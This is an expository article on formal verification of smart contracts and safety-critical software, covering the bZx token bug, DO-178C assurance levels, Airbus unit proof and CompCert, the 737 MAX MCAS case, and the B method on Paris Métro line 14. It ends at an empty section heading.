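# Formal Verification of Smart Contracts and of Safety-Critical Software: Adoption, Scale and the Value at Stake

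## What a correctness proof covers and how assurance levels are set

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or design meets its specification for every possible input. The specification states precisely, in logic, what the program must do or never do. Researchers have worked on such proofs since at least the 1960s, when Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra set out early techniques, as ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues recount in *Formal Methods in Industry*. Makers of aircraft, railway and some operating-system software have used them for decades. Since about 2018, developers have also applied them to smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move assets by their own rules and that anyone can call. A blockchain is a transaction record kept jointly by a network of computers so that no single party can quietly alter it.

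A fault in flight-control software can kill everyone on board, and a fault in a smart contract can let a stranger take all the funds it holds. People who rely on such programs want more assurance than passing tests can give. A proof gives them more, but it covers less than the word "correct" suggests.

### Proof and testing

A test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, roughly 3.4 × 10^38, so testers pick a sample and hope that the remaining cases behave like it. As ter Beek and colleagues put it, testing can show that a faulty run exists but not that none does. A proof works on the text of the program, with symbols in place of particular numbers, and its conclusion holds for every value the symbols can take.

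A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and some specifications cover very little. An engineer may prove that a program never divides by zero without proving that its answers are right. Functional correctness is the stronger property that the program does exactly what its specification says. Many proofs rely on invariants, which are statements that must be true in every state the program can reach. A proof usually covers source code or a model of it, while testing runs the compiled program on a real machine, so most engineers who use proofs also continue to test.

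### A token transfer that creates tokens

A token is an entry in a smart contract's table of balances. The contract records how many units each account owns, and a transfer lowers one entry and raises another. Suppose a programmer writes the transfer like this:

```
a := balance(from)
b := balance(to)
balance(from) := a - amount
balance(to)   := b + amount
```

The natural invariant is that the balances add up to the total supply. Call the table before the transfer B, the table after it B′, and the total supply S. The transfer keeps the invariant if the following formula is true for every table, every pair of accounts and every amount:

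> If ΣB = S and 0 ≤ amount ≤ B(from), then ΣB′ = S.

This is a proof obligation, a formula that a person or tool derives from the code and the specification, and that someone has to prove before the code counts as correct. To attempt the proof, we replace B′ with what the four lines compute.

If the sender and the receiver are different accounts, the sender's balance falls by the amount, the receiver's rises by the same amount, and the other balances don't change. The sum changes by −amount + amount = 0, so the formula holds.

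If the sender and recipient are the same account, x, both reads return B(x). The third line writes B(x) − amount, and the fourth overwrites that with B(x) + amount because it uses the old balance. So ΣB′ = S + amount, and the formula holds only for a transfer of zero. With a balance of 10 and a transfer of 4, the program writes 6 and then 14, creating 4 new tokens.

Swapping the second and third lines fixes the code. The program then reads the receiver's balance after it has lowered the sender's, so the self-transfer reads 10, writes 6, reads 6 and writes 10. Alternatively, the programmer could add the condition from ≠ to, which forbids self-transfers and would make the original formula provable. The code would have to check that condition, because a caller on a public blockchain may be trying to steal funds.

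The lending platform bZx had this bug in its iToken contract, and in September 2020 an attacker exploited it to take about $8 million worth of cryptocurrency. Two audits had missed it, as Milo, Nielsen and colleagues report in *Finding smart contract vulnerabilities with ConCert's property-based testing framework* (2022). They rebuilt the faulty transfer and found the bug without a proof, by generating random calls (10,000 by default) and checking after each that the sum of balances had not changed. A test aimed at self-transfers would also have caught the bug, but a tester would have to suspect the problem already to write one, which checking the sum does not require.

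A proof attempt has to deal with the case where sender and receiver are the same account, but random tests may miss it, depending on how the tester draws the accounts. A generator that picks both from a pool of three will pick the same account for both in a third of cases, while one that draws from all 2^160 possible Ethereum addresses will almost never do so.

The invariant alone is a weak specification. A transfer that took the tokens from a bystander would preserve the sum, and so would one that did nothing. Functional correctness would require the right balances to change by the right amount and all others to stay the same. Even that covers only a single call. Dexter, an exchange contract on the Tezos blockchain, had a proof of functional correctness, but an early version contained a flaw that only a sequence of calls could expose. Other requirements concern what must remain possible.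 Milo and colleagues wrote five safety properties for the contract that sold the Basic Attention Token, including that money should never be permanently stuck in the contract. Only one of the five held in their tests.

### Four families of methods

Deductive verification mechanises the derivation above. The programmer annotates each function with a precondition, which states what must hold when the function starts, and a postcondition, which states what must hold when it ends. Loops usually need an invariant as well. A tool computes the proof obligations from the annotated code, using rules that go back to Hoare, and passes them to automatic provers. If a prover fails to prove an obligation, the engineer has to work out whether the code is wrong, the annotation is too weak, or the formula is true but hard to prove. People turn to interactive tools for the hard cases, according to Fraunhofer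 FOKUS's *Formal verification for functional safety*.

Abstract interpretation requires much less from the user, who in the basic case supplies only the program. The analyser runs the program on coarse descriptions of data, for instance that a balance lies between 0 and 10. Each description includes every value the program could really produce, so the analysis misses no error of the kind it looks for, but it does raise false alarms. For example, if two balances always add up to 10, an analyser that records only a separate range for each will warn that the sum might reach 20, even when the transfer code is right. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) names Astrée as a successful analyser of this type, and its makers built it for a restricted class of software. Engineers also combine methods. On flight-control software at Dassault-Aviation, abstract interpretation proved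 about 85 percent of the assertions about abnormal inputs, and deductive verification proved the rest.

Model checking explores every state of a finite model. The user supplies the model and the property, and the checker automatically returns either a confirmation or a counterexample, which is a step-by-step run that ends in a violation. For the token transfer, a model with three accounts and balances from 0 to 10 has 11^3 = 1,331 possible tables, and a checker would find the self-transfer violation almost at once. With twenty accounts there are about 6.7 × 10^20 tables, and a checker that visits states one by one will not finish, a problem known as state explosion. Shrinking the model avoids this, but then the confirmation covers only the small model, and a model that omits self-transfers would pass.

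Proof assistants, such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Lean, require the user to do most of the work, by writing the proof or guiding the tool through it. The assistant checks every step and can fill in some of them. It can handle systems with infinitely many states, so the two-case argument about the transfer would cover any number of accounts. Writing the proofs takes considerable labour. *Extracting Smart Contracts Tested and Verified in Coq* (2020) reports about 500 lines of proof for a single escrow contract, which holds a payment until a sale is complete. An assistant also gives little help when the theorem is false, because a stuck proof looks much the same whether the theorem is false or the user has not found the right argument. It will also accept a valid proof of a theorem that does not state what the user intended.

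### The trusted base

A proof's trusted base is everything it assumes to be correct: the specification, the model of the machine, the compiler unless it has been verified, and the proof checker. The derivation in the token example assumed that balances were ordinary integers, but the iToken contract kept them in 256-bit variables, which cannot exceed 2^256 − 1. Under the corrected code no balance can exceed S, so every balance fits in its variable if S does. A proof about the real contract would have to include this step and show that no other function writes to the table.

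Compilers are a larger part of the trusted base. Moy and Ledinot explain that most avionics companies do not try to show that a compiler is correct, because it takes too much effort. Instead, they examine the compiler's output to check that what they proved about the source code still holds for the executable. Blockchain developers face the same problem with bytecode, the low-level instructions that the blockchain executes. ConCert, the framework of Milo and colleagues, translates a contract from Rocq into a blockchain's own language, and this translation is largely verified. The trusted base still includes the final printing step, the table that matches ConCert's operations to those of the blockchain, and the compiler that produces the bytecode.

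Proofs also rest on assumptions about the system's environment, such as the range of values a sensor can deliver. If the sensor exceeds that range, the theorem is still true but no longer applies. The specification is the hardest part to check. Tools can confirm that the requirements cover every input and that their cases do not overlap, but no formal method can detect every requirement that the engineers forgot to write down.

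### How aviation and industry grade software

Few programs justify all this effort. Regulated industries decide how much evidence to require by assigning assurance levels based on the harm a failure could cause.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts aircraft failure conditions into five classes by severity and sets an acceptable probability for each. The avionics software standard DO-178C assigns each program an assurance level based on the worst failure condition it could lead to.

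| Software level | Failure condition | Typical effect | Acceptable average probability of the condition per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 10^−9 or less |
| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew that can no longer be relied on | About 10^−7 or less |
| C | Major | Physical distress, a significant rise in crew workload | About 10^−5 or less |
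| D | Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 10^−3 or less |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement |

The last column applies to the failure condition in the aircraft's systems, not to the software. A software level sets a list of objectives. Holloway, in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, counts 71 of them at level A, 69 at level B and none at level E. One objective is that the executable code complies with the high-level requirements, and another is that the tests have executed every statement. A supplement, DO-333, allows proof to replace some tests.

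DO-178C dates from 2011 and is still the current version, according to RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*. The law requires manufacturers to meet the airworthiness rules, not DO-178C itself, and the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises the standard as one acceptable way to do so. EASA, the European regulator, takes the same position in *AMC 20-115D* (2017), and a manufacturer that uses another method must show an equivalent level of software safety.

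The figure of one in a billion (10^−9 per flight hour) is a limit on the probability of each catastrophic failure condition. It comes from the certification of Concorde. The British authority wanted the probability of all catastrophic system failures together to stay below 10^−7 per flight hour, assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred such failure conditions, and divided. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) derives the same number from the accident record of earlier aircraft. They had about one serious accident per million hours, and about a tenth of these came from system failures, which gives a rate of 10^−7 per hour to divide among a hundred catastrophic conditions. The FAA adds that its values are not accident-rate goals, and that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable.

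No one has measured a program's failure rate at that level either, because the testing would take a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, as Rushby notes in *Aircraft Software Certification*. Regulators instead ask for evidence of correctness, and for more of it at higher assurance levels. Rushby calls this a conundrum, since it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower rate of failure. One answer in the research literature is that the evidence raises the probability that the program has no faults, in which case it will never fail. Holloway finds that DO-178C rests on a related assumption. If the system engineers have given the software the right requirements, confidence that it meets them is enough for confidence that it will not contribute to an unsafe condition. Aviation therefore has its own trusted base, and the requirements are the central part.

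Outside aviation, the general standard for electronic control and protection systems, such as the emergency shutdown for a chemical plant, is IEC 61508. A hazard and risk analysis first sets the target, as the ILO Encyclopaedia describes. There are four target levels, called safety integrity levels (SILs), each about ten times stricter than the one below. For a protection system that acts on demand, Analog Devices' *Safety Matters* gives the reduction in risk as a factor of 10 for SIL 1 and 10,000 for SIL 4. The labels run in the opposite order to aviation's, with the highest number for the gravest risk. The second edition is in use, and a third is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

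### What is different about smart contracts

Anyone can call a contract on an open network such as Ethereum, and its bytecode is public even if its developers do not publish the source. An attacker can take as long as needed to study the program and then send the one input that breaks it. This makes it hard to apply aviation-style probabilities to smart contracts. The FAA's definition of the external events that a safety assessment considers excludes sabotage and other intentional acts, which are the main danger to a smart contract. Random callers would almost never make a self-transfer, but one becomes almost certain once somebody sees how to profit from it.

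Transactions are also hard to reverse. To undo one, most of the network has to agree to return to an earlier state, and those who refuse may carry on with the old record as a separate blockchain. Olivieri and Spoto (2024), in *Software verification challenges in the blockchain ecosystem*, know of one such reversal on a popular network, which Ethereum carried out after a theft of more than $50 million from a contract called the DAO. bZx recovered its $8 million without a reversal, because the attacker returned the money after getting caught, according to The Block's *DeFi protocol bZx attacked once again, lost $8 million*.

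Developers can repair some contracts after release, although Milo and colleagues state that nobody can change the code once it is on the blockchain, and Olivieri and Spoto call contracts typically immutable. bZx paused the creation and redemption of its tokens within hours of noticing the bug and resumed after a fix. The security firm Neodyme found a critical bug in a shared lending contract on the Solana blockchain, with about $2.6 billion at risk, and the projects that used the code fixed it by updating promptly. On Ethereum, developers who want to be able to repair a contract often split it in two. One part holds the assets and forwards each call to the other, which an administrator can replace. This adds to the trusted base, because a proof about the old code does not cover its replacement, and whoever can replace the code may also control the assets.

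Smart contracts are also hard to test realistically. Olivieri and Spoto point out that trials on a public network can incur real fees and expose the code to attackers, while a private network is cheap but lacks most of the conditions of real use. They conclude that verifying smart contracts is more like verifying critical software than checking ordinary desktop programs.

DO-178C takes effect through the approval of aircraft and their equipment, and IEC 61508 covers the safety of electronic control and protection systems. Smart contracts seem to have no comparable legal scale of assurance levels. Rules on crypto-assets are changing quickly, however, and some jurisdiction may already have begun to grade contracts by the harm they could do. Where none has, developers decide for themselves whether an audit is enough or whether a contract should also have a proof.

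## Airbus flight software: proofs in place of unit tests

Aircraft software has high-level requirements, which state what the whole program must do, and low-level requirements, which state what each function must do. In the traditional process, engineers test each function on its own against its low-level requirements (unit testing) and then test the assembled program against the high-level ones. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas et al., 2018) describes how this worked at Airbus. Designers wrote the low-level requirements as informal pseudo-code, testers worked out inputs and expected outputs from it by hand, and colleagues reviewed the tests for misreadings. Over the past two decades, Airbus has replaced a growing part of this work with proofs.

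### The first tools

Airbus began moving proof tools from research to its development teams in 2001. The first were Caveat, aiT and Stackanalyzer, according to *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, 2009). Caveat is a deductive verifier for C programs from CEA, the French atomic energy research agency. Airbus engineers used it to prove that individual C functions meet their low-level requirements, a method called unit proof. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof replaced some of the testing for the A400M military transport and the A380 and A350 airliners.

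Of the other two tools, aiT computes an upper bound on the time a task can take, and Stackanalyzer computes an upper bound on the memory its stack can occupy. Timing matters because a flight-control program may have to produce new outputs every ten milliseconds, and a correct output is useless if it arrives late. Both tools use abstract interpretation and analyze the compiled program, because running time depends on the exact instructions and the processor. When they are imprecise, they overestimate, which wastes some processor time or memory but doesn't endanger the aircraft.

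Airbus had to qualify all three tools before their results could count towards certification. According to Souyris and colleagues, this meant running each tool on a set of representative cases and checking the results. Regulators therefore accepted Caveat's proofs partly because Caveat had passed tests, and the proof of every function it verified relies on Caveat working correctly.

### Clearing false alarms with Astrée

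Astrée, a later tool, looks for run-time errors in C programs, such as division by zero, arithmetic overflow and out-of-bounds array access. After many of these errors, the C standard no longer defines what the program does, so any proof about its results may no longer hold. In 2009 Airbus was still validating Astrée for future projects. Souyris and colleagues reported that it could analyse programs of 500,000 lines fast enough for industrial use, with almost no false alarms on the family of programs its makers had tuned it for. These were control programs generated automatically from graphical models, with a fixed schedule and short loops.

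Even on such programs, removing the last false alarms took work. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* (2007), Souyris and Delmas applied Astrée to an Airbus control program with about 200,000 lines and more than 10,000 global variables. Each run took about six hours. The first run raised 467 alarms, and better loop settings reduced the number to 327.

Many of the remaining alarms came from a function that interpolates between the entries of a table. The function divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries, and Astrée warned that this difference could be zero. The alarm was false, because neighbouring entries in the table that Souyris and Delmas examined always differ by more than 1. Astrée had analysed all positions in the table together, without recording which entries were neighbours. Souyris and Delmas added an instruction to the source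 code that made Astrée analyse each position separately. This reduced the total number of alarms to 11, because the same imprecision had also caused alarms later in the program.

At least one of the 11 was a true alarm. A line of code added two constants to get 3,090,427,953, which is too large for a signed 32-bit integer. Most compilers would do what the programmer meant, but the C standard does not guarantee it. Souyris and Delmas eventually reduced the false alarms to zero, and they stress that users have to resolve every alarm, because a real error can hide others. Astrée assumes that the program stops at an error, so if X can be zero and two successive lines divide by X, it reports only the first.

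### A unit proof from start to finish

Brahmi and colleagues illustrate unit proof with a real driver for direct memory access (DMA), a mechanism that copies data without occupying the processor. One function in the driver reports whether a transfer has finished by checking two bits of a 32-bit status register, which the hardware updates. The CB bit is 1 while the channel is busy, and the PE bit is 1 if a programming error has prevented the transfer.

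The designer starts by writing a contract, which consists of preconditions and postconditions, in an Airbus language named DCSL. In simpler notation, the contract for this function is:

```
s = the value read from the status register
always:                the function accesses the register once, to read it
if CB = 1:             it returns BUSY
if CB = 0 and PE = 1:  it returns ERROR
if CB = 0 and PE = 0:  it returns OK
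```

A programmer then writes the function in C. Without its comments and long names, it looks like this:

```
result = OK;
s = channel->SR;
if (s & 0x04)       result = BUSY;
else if (s & 0x10)  result = ERROR;
return result;
```

The masks 0x04 and 0x10 pick out the CB and PE bits. Next, a compiler translates the contract into annotations for Frama-C, the platform for analysing C programs that Airbus chose to replace Caveat. "CB = 1" becomes an operation on the whole 32-bit word, so the busy case turns into this condition:

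> If ((s & 4) >> 2) ≠ 0, then result = BUSY.

Frama-C works backwards from this condition through the code to obtain a proof obligation. The code has three paths, and the obligation has to hold on each:

- If s & 4 is not zero, the function returns BUSY, as the contract requires.
- If s & 4 is zero and s & 16 is not, the function returns ERROR. But then (s & 4) >> 2 is zero as well, which contradicts the assumption, so no busy channel can take this path.
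- If both are zero, the function returns OK, and the same contradiction rules the path out.

The ERROR and OK cases work the same way, so a proof by hand would have nine small steps, plus a check that each path reads the register exactly once. Frama-C completed the whole proof automatically. The proof covers all 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) values of the register.

If the programmer had checked the error bit before the busy bit, three tests would still pass and together execute every statement: one with only CB set, one with only PE set and one with neither. The proof would fail, because with both bits set the function would return ERROR, but the contract requires BUSY.

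The function must read the register only once because the hardware can change it at any moment, so reading it separately for each bit could combine values from different moments. Before the new process, Airbus could check such hardware accesses only in integration tests, after assembling the program. To check them in a unit proof, the tools replace each access with a call to a function that adds an entry to a list, and the contract states what the list must contain at the end.

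The proof assumes that the register's layout is correct, so it would still succeed if the designer and the programmer both copied the wrong bit positions from the hardware's data sheet. Unit proof also treats each function separately. When one function calls another, the proof shows that it passes the right values in the right order, but does not use what the other function does with them. Souyris and colleagues point out that unit proof therefore misses errors in which one programmer misunderstands what another's function does. In 2009 they were working on integration proof, which would cover whole groups of functions, but the process Brahmi and colleagues describe still relies on integration tests.

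### Replacing test coverage

Under DO-178C, testers must show that they have tested enough by covering every requirement and then measuring how much of the code their tests exercised (structural coverage). At level A, the strictest assurance level, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The three tests of the faulty DMA function would satisfy even that criterion.

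A proof never runs the code, so structural coverage has no direct meaning for it. Under DO-178B, the earlier version of the standard, Airbus had to agree an alternative with the certification authorities. *Formal Verification of Critical Aerospace Software* (Wiels, Delmas and colleagues, 2012) reports that it did so for the A380. DO-333, the formal methods supplement published with DO-178C in 2011, made an alternative to structural coverage a regular option. It replaces structural coverage with four activities, which Moy and Ledinot label "cover", "complete", "dataflow" and "extraneous".

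"Cover" means engineers prove every requirement and justify every assumption behind the proofs. "Complete" means the requirements specify an output for every input. In the DMA contract, two bits give four combinations. The busy case accounts for two, and the other cases for one each. If the designer had forgotten the OK case, the proofs of the other cases would still succeed, but Airbus's tool would report that the contract omitted some inputs. Engineers also check by hand that the contract gives each output a value in every case.

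For "dataflow", engineers show that each output of the code depends only on the inputs the design allows. For instance, the DMA function's result may depend only on the status register.

"Extraneous" code is code that no requirement calls for. Suppose a programmer added a branch to the DMA function that returned OK whenever a certain unused bit was 1. Tests based on the requirements might never set that bit, and structural coverage would show that the branch had not been executed. A proof would also expose the branch, because the function could return OK while the channel was busy. But code that can never run doesn't affect the result, so a proof can succeed despite it. DO-333 requires people to look for it by review or non-formal analysis. Moy and Ledinot explain that any practical tool for finding it would miss some cases, and that DO-178C does not accept tools that do.

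### Dassault-Aviation's robustness proofs

Airbus used proof mainly to show that functions give the right results on both normal and abnormal inputs. Dassault-Aviation tried it only for robustness, the ability to keep working correctly when inputs or conditions are abnormal. From 2004, a group there experimented on the flight-control software of its Falcon business jets. A code generator produces this software from a graphical model, and the units the group analysed averaged about 50,000 lines.

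Besides the absence of run-time errors, the group had to prove a few hundred assertions, about 90 percent of which only required a value to stay within a range. The group used the Frama-C platform for abstract interpretation and for deductive verification of the remaining assertions.

The trial offers little evidence on whether proof is cheaper than testing, because Dassault had never tested these assertions. It had found such tests costly and inconclusive, so its engineers justified the assertions by hand, which took about one person-month per release. Setting up the automatic analysis also took about a person-month, but the team that checked the model could then rerun the analysis without help until the algorithms changed significantly. Dassault therefore saved no effort on the first release, but saved about a person-month on each later one until such a change.

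### Cost and scale at Airbus

Verification accounted for about 70 percent of the cost of developing avionics software at Airbus in 2015, according to the abstract of a 2024 talk by David Delmas of Airbus at ETAPS, a group of software conferences. The following year, Airbus started to overhaul its whole process, aiming to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75 percent. That target excludes integration testing, so meeting it would reduce the total cost by less than 75 percent.

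In 2018 Airbus was using the new process on two medium-sized projects. Brahmi and colleagues state that about 90 percent of the code was suitable for unit proof. About 90 percent of the proofs ran automatically once engineers had written the loop invariants. For the DMA driver, tools generated 78 percent of the design, code and verification data, and people wrote the rest. These figures measure automation, and Airbus did not yet have firm measurements of productivity. Brahmi and colleagues were "very confident" of a 50 percent gain on design and unit verification but acknowledged that Airbus had not reached the 75 percent target.

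The proof tools had improved a good deal by then. *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson and Souyris, 2017) describes how CEA and Airbus raised the share of proofs that Frama-C completes automatically. That share probably affects cost more than any other technical factor, since an engineer must spend time on each proof the tool doesn't complete.

Better figures followed after two years of use. Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues (2019), in *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method*, report on three new products and about 60 developers:

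| Measure | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| C functions | 3,315 | |
| C functions that passed unit proof | about 3,265 | 98.5% of C functions |
| C functions that needed hand-written loop invariants | 336 | 10% of C functions |
| C functions that needed some interactive proof | 75 | 2.3% of C functions |
| Assembly routines, which only tests can check | 230 | about 6.5% of all functions and routines |

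Unit proof therefore covered about 92 percent of all functions and routines. Developers took a twelve-day course before they started, and the projects kept to their schedules. Airbus made the process mandatory for all new avionics software it develops in-house. Neither the 2019 results nor Delmas's 2024 abstract includes cost figures, so they don't show whether Airbus reached its 75 percent target.

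The success rate of 98.5 percent is impressive, but the theorems are modest because a low-level contract is usually close to the code. The DMA contract, for example, distinguishes the same three cases as the C function, so the proof is easy and mostly catches coding slips. Some developers even wrote the contract after the code, and others split their designs into too many small functions. The tools also had trouble with some data structures, such as linked lists.

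Airbus has not proved that a whole program meets its high-level requirements. Brahmi and colleagues wrote in 2018 that completely formal development was "still not quite tractable for most avionics software products". For whole programs, Airbus proves more general properties, including the absence of run-time errors and, according to Delmas, portability, meaning that a program behaves the same on processors that store the bytes of a number in opposite orders. His analysis can prove portability for programs of up to a million lines. Wiels and colleagues put the avionics of a single A380 at more than 100 million lines.

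Airbus will also continue to test on real hardware because DO-178 requires it. Souyris and colleagues add a practical reason. A new aircraft often has new computers as well as new software, and large test campaigns reveal faults in both, including hardware faults that a proof about C code would not find.

### A verified compiler

Airbus proves properties of C code, but the aircraft runs the compiler's output, which engineers normally have to examine as well. CompCert, a C compiler first released in 2008, removes most of this work. It comes with a machine-checked proof, written in Rocq, that the code it generates behaves as the C source prescribes. The proof covers the compiler itself, so engineers don't have to repeat it for each program.

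The proof does not cover every step of compilation. The CompCert project's release notes mention an unverified part of the front end, which reads the C source. AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert* explains that ordinary tools turn the generated assembly code into an executable file, which a separate checker then compares with the assembly code. The theorem also depends on the source program having defined behaviour, which is another reason to rule out run-time errors with Astrée first.

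CompCert took about fifteen years to go from its first trials at Airbus to qualification. Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues evaluated it for level A flight-control software in 2011, comparing the worst-case execution times of the code it generated with those of code from the compiler then in use. By 2018 Airbus was transferring CompCert to operational projects and planned to use its new process for the Multi-Function Computer of the ATR 42 and 72 regional turboprops. CompCert obtained its qualification for the new version of that computer at the beginning of 2026. AbsInt, which sells the compiler, did the qualification work with guidance from Airbus, and the CompCert project describes it as "a huge effort".

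AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation (MFC_NG)* says that proofs about the source code can now replace some of the tests on the compiled code. Before this qualification, no manufacturer had been able to claim certification credit under DO-178C for its choice of compiler.

### When the requirements are wrong

Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that nobody had attributed a death to faulty implementation of software requirements since DO-178B appeared in 1992. Proof accounts for little of this strong record, since nearly all of that software went through conventional testing and review. The claim also covers only the step from requirements to code, and they add that the errors found in systems already in service tend to be in the requirements.

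Two later accidents showed how much that distinction matters. A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had added a function to the aircraft, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large. MCAS took this angle from a single sensor. On both flights the sensor read far too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

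The final report on the Lion Air crash by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee lists the reliance on one sensor and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond among the contributing factors. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined those assumptions in 2019. Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", two classes below "catastrophic". It had tested such activations in a simulator, but without the false sensor reading and the cockpit alerts that would come with it.

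MCAS met its requirements. A contract for it might have been "if the measured angle exceeds the limit, command nose down", and a unit proof of correct code would have succeeded. The contract would also have passed DO-333's completeness check, because it specifies an output for every reading, including false ones. Catching the fault required asking what happens when the sensor is wrong, which is part of the aircraft's safety analysis.

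The same aircraft also had a kind of fault that proof can catch. Its requirements included an alert for when the two angle sensors disagreed. Boeing said in 2019 that the display software did not meet this requirement, because the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator. The Indonesian investigators counted the missing alert as another contributing factor, so the record that Moy and Ledinot described in 2013 may no longer fully hold. For MCAS itself, Boeing had to change the requirements. The revised version compares both sensors, does not activate if they disagree, and pushes the nose down only once for each high reading.

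## The driverless Paris Métro line 14: code derived from a proved model

Airbus's programmers write C by hand and then prove that each function meets its contract, but the builders of Paris Métro line 14 started with a mathematical model of the train-protection software. They proved properties of the model and refined it step by step until a translator could turn it into Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical systems. The line opened in October 1998 as the first fully automated line in the Paris network, with no driver on board to catch software errors.

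### Origins of the B method

The method came out of trouble with SACEM, an earlier computerised speed-protection system. RATP, the public company that runs the Paris metro, introduced SACEM on the suburban line RER A in the late 1980s. Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, recalls that track trials revealed unsafe behaviour after the validation tests had ended. A group of software experts then attempted a proof by hand and found safety bugs that the tests had missed. According to an RATP presentation on the Atelier B website (2001), the total was about 20 errors in design or code, and the work delayed the opening by a year.

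One of those experts was Jean-Raymond Abrial, the inventor of the B method. From 1993, RATP paid for an industrial version of Atelier B, the software that supports the method. In 1995 it required its supplier, Matra Transport International (now part of Siemens), to use B for line 14's train protection.

### A small refinement

A development in B starts with an abstract machine, which consists of variables, an invariant and operations that change the variables. The following example is much simpler than anything on line 14. It divides a track into blocks and requires that no two trains are ever in the same block.

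```
variable    where     the block that each train is in
invariant   if t ≠ u, then where(t) ≠ where(u)

move(t, a, b)         train t asks to go from block a to block b
  requires  where(t) = a
  effect    if no train is in b:  where(t) := b
            otherwise:            nothing changes
```

This machine creates two proof obligations. The starting positions must satisfy the invariant, and the operation must preserve it:

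> If no two trains share a block and where(t) = a, then no two trains share a block after move(t, a, b).

The proof is short. Only train t changes its block, and it enters b only if b is empty, so it can't end up sharing b with another train.

The machine defines what "move" must achieve but not how a computer finds out whether b is empty. A refinement settles this by replacing the variable with an array that records the state of each block:

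```
variable    state     FREE or OCCUPIED for each block
link        state[x] = OCCUPIED exactly when some train is in block x

move(t, a, b)
  if state[b] = FREE then
      state[a] := FREE
      state[b] := OCCUPIED
```

The link, usually called the gluing invariant, ties the new variable to the old one. Again there are two obligations. The starting array must match the starting positions, and the two versions of the operation must stay in step:

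> If the invariant and the link hold and where(t) = a, then the link still holds after both versions of move(t, a, b) have run.

If state[b] is OCCUPIED, the link implies that a train is in b, so neither version changes anything. If state[b] is FREE, then b is empty, so the abstract version puts t there and state[b] correctly becomes OCCUPIED. Blocks other than a and b don't change.

That leaves block a, which the array now marks FREE. Train t has left it, but the program never checks whether a second train is still there. It doesn't need to, because a second train in a would have shared the block with t before the move, and the invariant rules that out. The engineer has already proved the invariant for the abstract machine, so the program is right to free the block.

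If a programmer forgot the line that frees block a, the proof obligation would fail, because the array would mark an empty block OCCUPIED. Trains would not collide, but they would leave empty blocks marked OCCUPIED behind them and eventually all stop.

Engineers repeat this step until they reach a version, called the implementation, that uses only constructs the translator can turn into Ada. The chain of links carries the original invariant down to the implementation. Engineers also have to split up large models. An implementation can call the operations of another abstract machine, and the engineers then have to prove that the "requires" condition holds at each call. They can ignore how the other machine works inside, which keeps each proof obligation small.

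### What Matra proved and which tests it dropped

Behm, Benoit and colleagues (1999), in *Météor*, described the development under the project's original name. Abrial, in *Formal Methods*, later compared its size with that of a second B project, the driverless shuttle at Paris's Roissy airport:

| | Line 14 (opened 1998) | Roissy shuttle (opened 2007) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 |
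| Lines of Ada generated from them | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share that needed interactive proof | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Estimated effort for interactive proofs | 7.1 person-months | 4.6 person-months |

On line 14, the prover completed about 92 percent of the proof obligations automatically, and people guided it through the remaining 2,250 or so. *New Ways of Using Formal Models in Industry* (Leuschel, 2021) gives lower figures of 110,000 lines of B and 83 percent automatic proof, perhaps counted at a different stage of the project.

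Abrial's figure of seven person-months, which is very low for software of this size, covers only the interactive proofs and assumes that a person completes 15 a day. It excludes the work of writing the model, which is a third longer than the Ada code, and of correcting the model when a proof obligation turned out to be false.

Matra did no unit testing of the software it developed in B, but it kept the integration tests and the validation of the whole system. Abrial reports that all the global tests succeeded.

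### The record since 1998

Bonvoisin, who headed RATP's reliability and safety division, wrote in 2016 that the line 14 software had never needed modification. Leuschel reported in 2021 that it was still version 1.0 and had caused no issues.

That record has ended because the software is no longer in use. According to Siemens Mobility's *Metro line 14 in Paris*, a new automation system replaced the old one and carried its first passengers on 26 February 2024. Four months later, *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024), published by CLEARSY, which sells Atelier B, stated that the software first developed with B "continues to guarantee the safety and reliability" of the line. This is hard to reconcile with the replacement unless it refers to the new software. The new software may well have been developed with B too. Essamé and Dollé report in *B in Large-Scale Projects* that Siemens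 adopted B for all its safety-critical train-control software after line 14, although Siemens's account of the upgrade doesn't mention the method.

Twenty-five years without a known software fault is an excellent result, even if the reports come from the operator, the tool vendor and researchers who build tools for B. But nobody built a second version of the software by conventional means, so the record doesn't show how much the method contributed. Bonvoisin reports a similar record for SACEM, with no unsafe behaviour in 26 years of operation, although experts applied proof there only after programmers had written the code.

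From 2010, RATP applied its own proof method, PERF, to train-control software for lines 5 and 13, separately from the suppliers' validation. PERF translates existing software into a formal model, and a proof engine then either proves each safety requirement or produces a counterexample. Bonvoisin reports that every use of PERF revealed unsafe bugs that validation had missed. He doesn't say how many, but because both methods checked the same software, this is stronger evidence for proof than line 14's clean record.

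### What lay outside the proof

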